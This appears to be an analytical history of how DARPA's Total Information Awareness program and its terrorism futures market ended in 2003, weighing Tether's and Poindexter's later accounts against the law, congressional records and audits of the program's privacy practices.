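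The moral objection did not depend on the details. Wyden said that an academic argument over how well markets predict "misses the central point". The strongest form of the objection is that a government should not invite people to profit from killings it has a duty to prevent, even if it learns something from their bets. Wyden said that anyone who knew of a coming attack should call the FBI, not buy contracts. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan would feel on learning that an ally had opened betting on his overthrow. Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked how long it would be before traders tried to cause the result they had bet on.

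The small stakes largely meet Daschle's objection, at least for the trial, but not Dorgan's, because a $30 bet would insult the king as much as a $3,000 one. The designers could have met much of that objection by dropping the contracts on casualties and named leaders and keeping those on trade, growth and general instability. Neither Warner nor Tether seems to have considered this on Tuesday morning.

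### Poindexter's letter

By 31 July a senior defense official had told reporters that Poindexter would offer his resignation within a few weeks, according to The Washington Times (2003). His five-page resignation letter to Tether came on 12 August, and he left on 29 August. Route Fifty's *In his resignation, Poindexter defends projects* (2003) summarized his reasons as the political climate and ignorance about his programs.

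CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap* quoted Poindexter's regret that DARPA had failed to "reassure the public that we do not intend to spy on them". He complained that press conferences and the media had distorted FutureMAP, but admitted that a contractor had made this possible with "extremely bad examples that had not been approved". His account puts too much of the blame on the contractor, Net Exchange, since DARPA itself had used an attack on Israel as an example. He repeated Tether's position that the decision whether to search private records was not DARPA's to make. He reported that in a recent test, tools for sharing existing intelligence had produced analyses in a tenth of the usual time. He hoped Congress would continue "at least the non-controversial parts" of the work.

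### How the office closed

The Senate had moved to end TIA before the market became news, including a ban on all TIA research in its July defense spending bill. The White House opposed the ban, calling TIA "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism" (The Washington Times, 2003). The House bill would have barred only domestic use of TIA without Congress's specific approval, so negotiators from the two houses had to choose. Wyden said that discovering the market had given him "additional incentive" to press for eliminating TIA, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). The controversy over the market probably helped the Senate's version win.

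The negotiators' report appeared on 24 September. In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the negotiators wrote that they were "concerned about the activities of the Information Awareness Office" and directed DARPA to close it immediately. Only four of the office's efforts could stay at DARPA: early detection of biological attacks, two war-gaming projects, and the automated processing of foreign speech and text. DARPA had to give up the rest, including database searching, face and gait recognition, and Genisys Privacy Protection, the research on the safeguards Tether had described to Congress in May.

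Section 8131 of the law barred any federal department from spending money on TIA, its components or its successors. But it made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which were funded through the intelligence budget and described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only for the military and foreign intelligence work that the Wyden amendment had exempted, but the new wording protected only US citizens, dropping the amendment's protection for permanent residents. The public text does not identify the tools or the agencies that received them, but its description fits much of what analysts had been using at TIA's test sites.

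Wyden announced, "The lights are out," but Poindexter told Chief Security Officer (2004) that TIA had gone away "in name only". In his 2007 interview for DARPA, Tether likewise said that TIA "didn't die" and that Congress had only taken it away from his agency. The text of the law supports Poindexter and Tether's account better than Wyden's.

Tether's other claim, "I just went and disbanded it", needs more qualification. He acknowledged that members of Congress had been demanding the closure, and said he had concluded that continuing would be counterproductive. As director he presumably gave the order. But in August Poindexter was still hoping to save part of the program, and in September Congress both ordered the office closed and cut off its funding, leaving Tether nothing to decide. Tether also recalled "orchestrating" the end and having many supporters in the private meetings where Congress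 settled the terms. If he remembered correctly, he helped secure the exception for foreign intelligence, and had more to do with saving TIA's tools than with closing its office.

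## How the dispute changed DARPA's dealings with Congress

### The private meetings

Before the dispute, Tether wanted little from Congress except time. Asked what he needed from it, he said members should understand "that patience does pay off", according to Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks return to 'swashbuckling' days* (2002). He then had to go to Capitol Hill over TIA, where he did most of his persuading in private.

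In the first of his two interviews for DARPA, in 2007, Tether said he had talked about TIA one on one with more than 50 senators and at least a hundred representatives, although he had not counted. In 2009 he estimated perhaps 60 senators and "a couple hundred, maybe 300" representatives. His Senate estimates are close, but his House estimate doubled or tripled in under two years.

The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since "at least a hundred" is a minimum, but Tether did not list the meetings in either one. About 45 weeks passed between the first press reports and the end of September 2003, when Congress passed the law closing the office. Over that period, the 2007 figures imply a little over three meetings a week, and the highest 2009 figures imply eight. The earlier figures are more believable because Tether was also running DARPA, unless by 2009 he was including group briefings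 or later meetings. Under either account, he spent a lot of time on these meetings.

Tether said that members usually understood once he had explained the program, but it is unclear how many he persuaded. The Senate still voted for a total ban, while the House wanted a narrower one. This difference fits his recollection that senators caused nearly all the trouble, but the House may have been friendlier even before he explained the program.

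Tether thought little of public hearings, calling them "a kabuki dance" in which each side performs its part and seldom gets into an issue. The hearing of 6 May 2003 partly supports his view. The transcript by the House Committee on Government Reform shows that two of the three members present spoke kindly of DARPA before he testified. Miller called TIA "relatively transparent", and Clay thanked DARPA for sending its testimony on time, which the other two agencies had not done. But Clay and Putnam then got Tether to make admissions about the Privacy Act and transportation records. Those admissions are in the public transcript, while what he told 50 or 60 senators in their offices can't be checked.

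### "Make a law"

Tether said he never found an answer to one senator's argument that DARPA meant well, but that if it ever developed the technology, "somebody's going to use it domestically". Tether replied that Congress had the power to forbid that and should outlaw any use outside the military. By his account, none of the members wanted to, and they preferred to "kill the baby in the crib" so they would not have to write the law later.

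Tether also pointed out that companies were already doing much of what worried members of Congress. Members answered that companies could not take away anyone's liberty, and Tether came to see this as the real issue. But the line between companies and the government was not so clear, because part of DARPA's research concerned what the government could learn from companies' records.

Tether was wrong that Congress would not pass a law. The Wyden amendment was very close to what he was asking for, and the ACLU described it as a ban on using TIA against Americans. The law that closed the office kept similar limits on the surviving tools. He had a better case if he meant a general law, because both measures covered only TIA and related programs and did not settle when other agencies could search records about Americans.

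It is harder to say whether a legal ban can restrain a tool once it exists, and the senators had reasons to doubt it. At the May hearing, Admiral Loy compared his agency's system for screening airline passengers to a closet rod on which the government could hang more uses over time. He said the system would look for foreign terrorists "at the moment", although he accepted that extending it beyond air travel would need Congress's approval. Members also had reason to doubt the "make a law" defense of Total Information Awareness because Poindexter, who ran the program, had once looked for a gap in a law Congress had passed.

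Tether's attitude to rules might also have worried them. In 2009 he said that DARPA always acted legally but got "right up against" the limit, and that if a regulation did not say something was illegal, DARPA would do it. He was talking mainly about spending rules, and he reasonably complained that bureaucracies add needless restrictions of their own. Still, a ban on domestic use would have needed very careful drafting to bind an agency that read rules this way. Bans can also lapse. Tether cited the ban on AK-47s as a successful one, but Congress had let its 1994 ban on new semiautomatic versions expire in 2004, more than two years before he cited it.

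One weakness of stopping the research was that other agencies continued similar work. Ramasastry (2004) noted in *The Safeguards Needed for Government Data Mining* that the government was still using such techniques after TIA ended, for example to screen airline passengers. The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, an outside panel advising the Pentagon, listed more examples in *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004), including a Treasury network for investigating financial crime, a research center based in the National Security Agency, and MATRIX, a system linking police records in eight states with other databases, some of them private. The committee added that work like TIA "may be continuing" under the exception for foreign intelligence.

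After closing DARPA's office, Congress soon faced the same legislative question over the passenger system, whose funding it stopped until its auditors had reviewed it. Tether was right that somebody would have to write rules for using these tools, but the senators were also right that a bare prohibition might not hold, especially where the use is secret and only the users know whether they are obeying. The advisory committee proposed something stronger than either side's position. According to the Computing Research Association (2004), it wanted the Defense Department to get outside approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on intelligence wiretaps, before revealing information that identified Americans.

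### Was DARPA nearly lost?

"I almost lost the Agency," Tether said in 2007. He described a dangerous mood in Congress, where people thought DARPA was out of control and were "getting poised to just put a lot of controls on us". Such controls would have fallen short of abolishing DARPA, and he named no bill or member of Congress that threatened the agency as a whole.

Congress closed Poindexter's office, one of eight at DARPA, which had a requested budget of $137.5 million in fiscal year 2003. Congress had made larger changes to DARPA's budget before. Larry Lynn, who directed DARPA in the mid-1990s, said in an interview for the agency that Congress cut about $250 million every year in his time. Raymond Colladay recalled in his own interview for DARPA that Congress typically added $200 million to $300 million in the late 1980s.

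Tether said that DARPA had suffered much worse losses earlier, when half of it went away in 1960, again in 1970 and again in the 1980s, each time because the government moved a large program elsewhere. During his own tenure, DARPA's spending on space grew from nothing in 2001 to more than half a billion dollars a year by 2007. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a frequent critic of government secrecy, told TechNewsWorld that the disputes concerned "two or three small programs", that most of DARPA's work was unaffected, and that "the money continues to flow".

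Tether could have heard a threat in private that was never carried out, but the public evidence shows that DARPA lost one program and a good deal of trust.

Tether's claim that he was nearly fired rests on a single conversation. Rumsfeld often communicated with him through intermediaries, and one of them, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, told him that "the Chief says you're getting close". Tether took this as a warning about his job, but it may have been partly a joke. By Tether's account, Rumsfeld wanted to bring back the old DARPA, whose director was on the verge of being fired, so "getting close" would have meant that Tether was doing what Rumsfeld had hired him to do. Tether laughed as he told the story. He kept the job until February 2009, when the Obama administration gave him two weeks to leave.

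The evidence that Rumsfeld protected DARPA is stronger, although it again comes mostly from Tether. He had heard that Rumsfeld repeatedly told the Pentagon's comptroller to leave DARPA's money alone. Within two days of Rumsfeld's departure, he said, the comptroller proposed taking $800 million from that year's budget, and Gordon England, the deputy secretary, had to stop it. If the figure is right, this proposal threatened far more of DARPA's money than the dispute over TIA had. Rumsfeld's support probably explains why DARPA's rivals inside the Pentagon could not exploit that dispute, but it did not stop Congress from closing the office that ran TIA.

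### The Grand Challenge

Tether credited DARPA's recovery to the Grand Challenge, a desert race for self-driving vehicles. "The Grand Challenge really saved DARPA," he said. He wanted driverless military convoys so that drivers would not be killed, and he hoped to interest young Americans in engineering. He had not planned the race as a response to the TIA dispute.

The first race, on 13 March 2004, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle first covered the 142 miles between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours. More than a hundred teams applied, and 15 vehicles proved safe enough to run. None got further than about seven miles. Twelve days later, Tether (2004) told a House Armed Services subcommittee that DARPA would have liked to award the prize but had got something "absolutely priceless" instead. He announced another race with a $2 million prize.

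Tether's recollection in 2007 was less cheerful. He said the reaction in Congress had been "there they go again", and that he "got a lot of heat". He thought it helped that constituents who had written to complain about TIA were now writing to ask for another race. He told nobody at DARPA how badly he needed a car to finish the 2005 race. He was hugely relieved when Stanford's car, Stanley, crossed the line, but as more cars followed he began to worry that the race would look too easy. Five cars completed the course, four of them within ten hours.

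The Grand Challenge, DARPA's desert race for driverless cars, probably did improve the agency's reputation, since it was easy to explain to voters and members of Congress pay attention to what voters tell them. But it came too late to have rescued DARPA from the dispute over TIA. Congress closed Poindexter's office in September 2003, more than five months before the first race and two years before any car finished one. TIA had ended and Poindexter had left by the time the first race began. DARPA then survived for another year and a half while its best-known project was a race that no car had finished.

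The wars also helped DARPA because, as Tether recalled, the armed services defended its budget once they saw it sending useful equipment to the troops. His March 2004 testimony described many such tools, including a hand-held phrase translator and a daily digest of Arabic news for American forces in Iraq. He did not list TIA among DARPA's eight main research areas, although Poindexter's office had funded similar translation work. By then he was presenting DARPA differently to Congress, and the race was only one part of that change.

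Tether said in 2007 that DARPA no longer had its authority to award prizes. He blamed this largely on jealousy in the Defense Department over the attention DARPA was getting. But DARPA cannot have lost the authority completely, because a third race, through simulated city traffic, paid out more than $3 million later that year.

### How two reviews judged DARPA

On 12 December 2003, after Congress had ended most of the program, the Department of Defense Inspector General published the audit that Senator Grassley had requested. *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) acknowledged that the technology could prove valuable against terrorism. Its main criticism was that DARPA had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, a formal study of what personal information a system will use, what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

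The law did not require an assessment, because it exempted intelligence systems and DARPA was using only intelligence and artificial data. The auditors thought DARPA should have done one anyway, since officials expected to give the tools to law enforcement and DARPA had already discussed with the FBI whether the bureau might join the experiments. They argued that without an assessment, the department risked paying for a system it could not legally use, or could use only after expensive changes.

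Tether said the auditors should have stated explicitly that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement, and that an assessment was not required. He wrote that any police use would need approval from Congress, and that the police agency would then have to do its own assessment. The auditors answered by quoting Aldridge, who had told the press that if TIA worked, it would go to intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

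Tether was right about the law, but the audit damaged his main defense of TIA. He had told Congress that DARPA only built tools and left their use to others, and the auditors listed that attitude among the causes of the problem. DARPA had excluded the Defense Department's experts on policy, privacy and law from its experiments, and Aldridge had approved the program without requiring their involvement. None of the three main contracts for TIA's architecture required work on privacy, although a subcontract under a fourth agreement did.

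The auditors gave DARPA some credit for its research on safeguards and for hiring outside institutes to study privacy, but found these efforts less thorough than an assessment. They reported no privacy violations, but declined a request from the department's director of research and engineering to state that there had been none.

In its March 2004 report, the advisory committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and wrote that DARPA had "stumbled badly" and significantly damaged its credibility with Congress and the public. The committee blamed DARPA's apparent insensitivity to privacy, its presentation of the program, and its unclear and inconsistent descriptions. Rumsfeld had appointed the members, so they were hard to dismiss as opponents of the administration.

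Tether's own words support the charge of inconsistency. In 2002 he told Government Executive that DARPA was developing ways to take in "financial transactions" and work out who was talking to whom. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Clay a year later about companies' transaction records. The earlier remark could have meant records that intelligence agencies already held, but few readers would have guessed that. The committee defined data mining as any government search of databases containing information about Americans, so Tether's distinction between data mining and pattern-based search was irrelevant to its recommendations.

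People close to the program mostly blamed poor communication. Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003) reports that researchers at a committee meeting on 30 September 2003 said TIA had died largely because DARPA did not explain its uses and safeguards better. Government Executive's *Defense official defends idea of data mining* (2003) quotes Robert Popp, who had been Poindexter's deputy, as saying they should have been "much more public" with Congress as soon as the distortions began. Michael Wynne, a senior Pentagon official, had given a different explanation at the committee's first public meeting in June, saying that DARPA had been marketing its programs "as broader than they were" (Nextgov, *Oversight bringing TIA into check*, 2003). If Wynne was right, some of the alarm came from people who had believed DARPA's own publicity, and replying to the newspapers faster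 would not have been enough.

### What lasted

Lasting changes in how DARPA handled privacy are hard to find, beyond what Congress wrote into the law closing the office. The auditors recommended that the department assess privacy before continuing any similar research and appoint an ombudsman to examine such technology, and the department agreed to both. But its director of research and engineering said the two oversight boards already did the equivalent of an assessment, and the auditors accepted this. It is unclear whether anyone ever became ombudsman. The Department of Defense (2004) praised the advisory committee's report as "a useful contribution to the national dialogue" and noted that several of the issues were outside the department's responsibility.

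In August 2007, three months after Tether complained that nobody would legislate, Congress passed a more general law, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act. The act only requires agencies to disclose, in annual reports, their pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime. TIA had made data mining notorious, but so had the passenger system and others, so DARPA's program was at most one of the causes of the law.

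Tether thought the dispute mainly affected his access to members of Congress. He said in 2009 that they had let him in because "they wanted to beat on me", and that he had used the time to explain the rest of DARPA's work. He could not think of anyone in Congress who had been briefed and was not "an absolute fan", though in 2007 he had acknowledged that a few senators were only "somewhat mollified". His habit of saying that strategy is "always best written after the fact" is a good reason to be careful with his account.

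Relations had recovered by then. Tether (2007) and Tether (2008) are routine statements to the same subcommittee that had heard about the first race. The government was also creating two agencies modeled on DARPA, one for energy research and one for intelligence research. Tether said he had worked to establish both, partly because he feared that Congress would otherwise assign their work to DARPA.

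Tether had also become warier. In 2007 he mentioned a new program in behavioral or anthropological research that had "the potential to be a TIA". He said he was watching it very carefully but was not worried enough to stop it.
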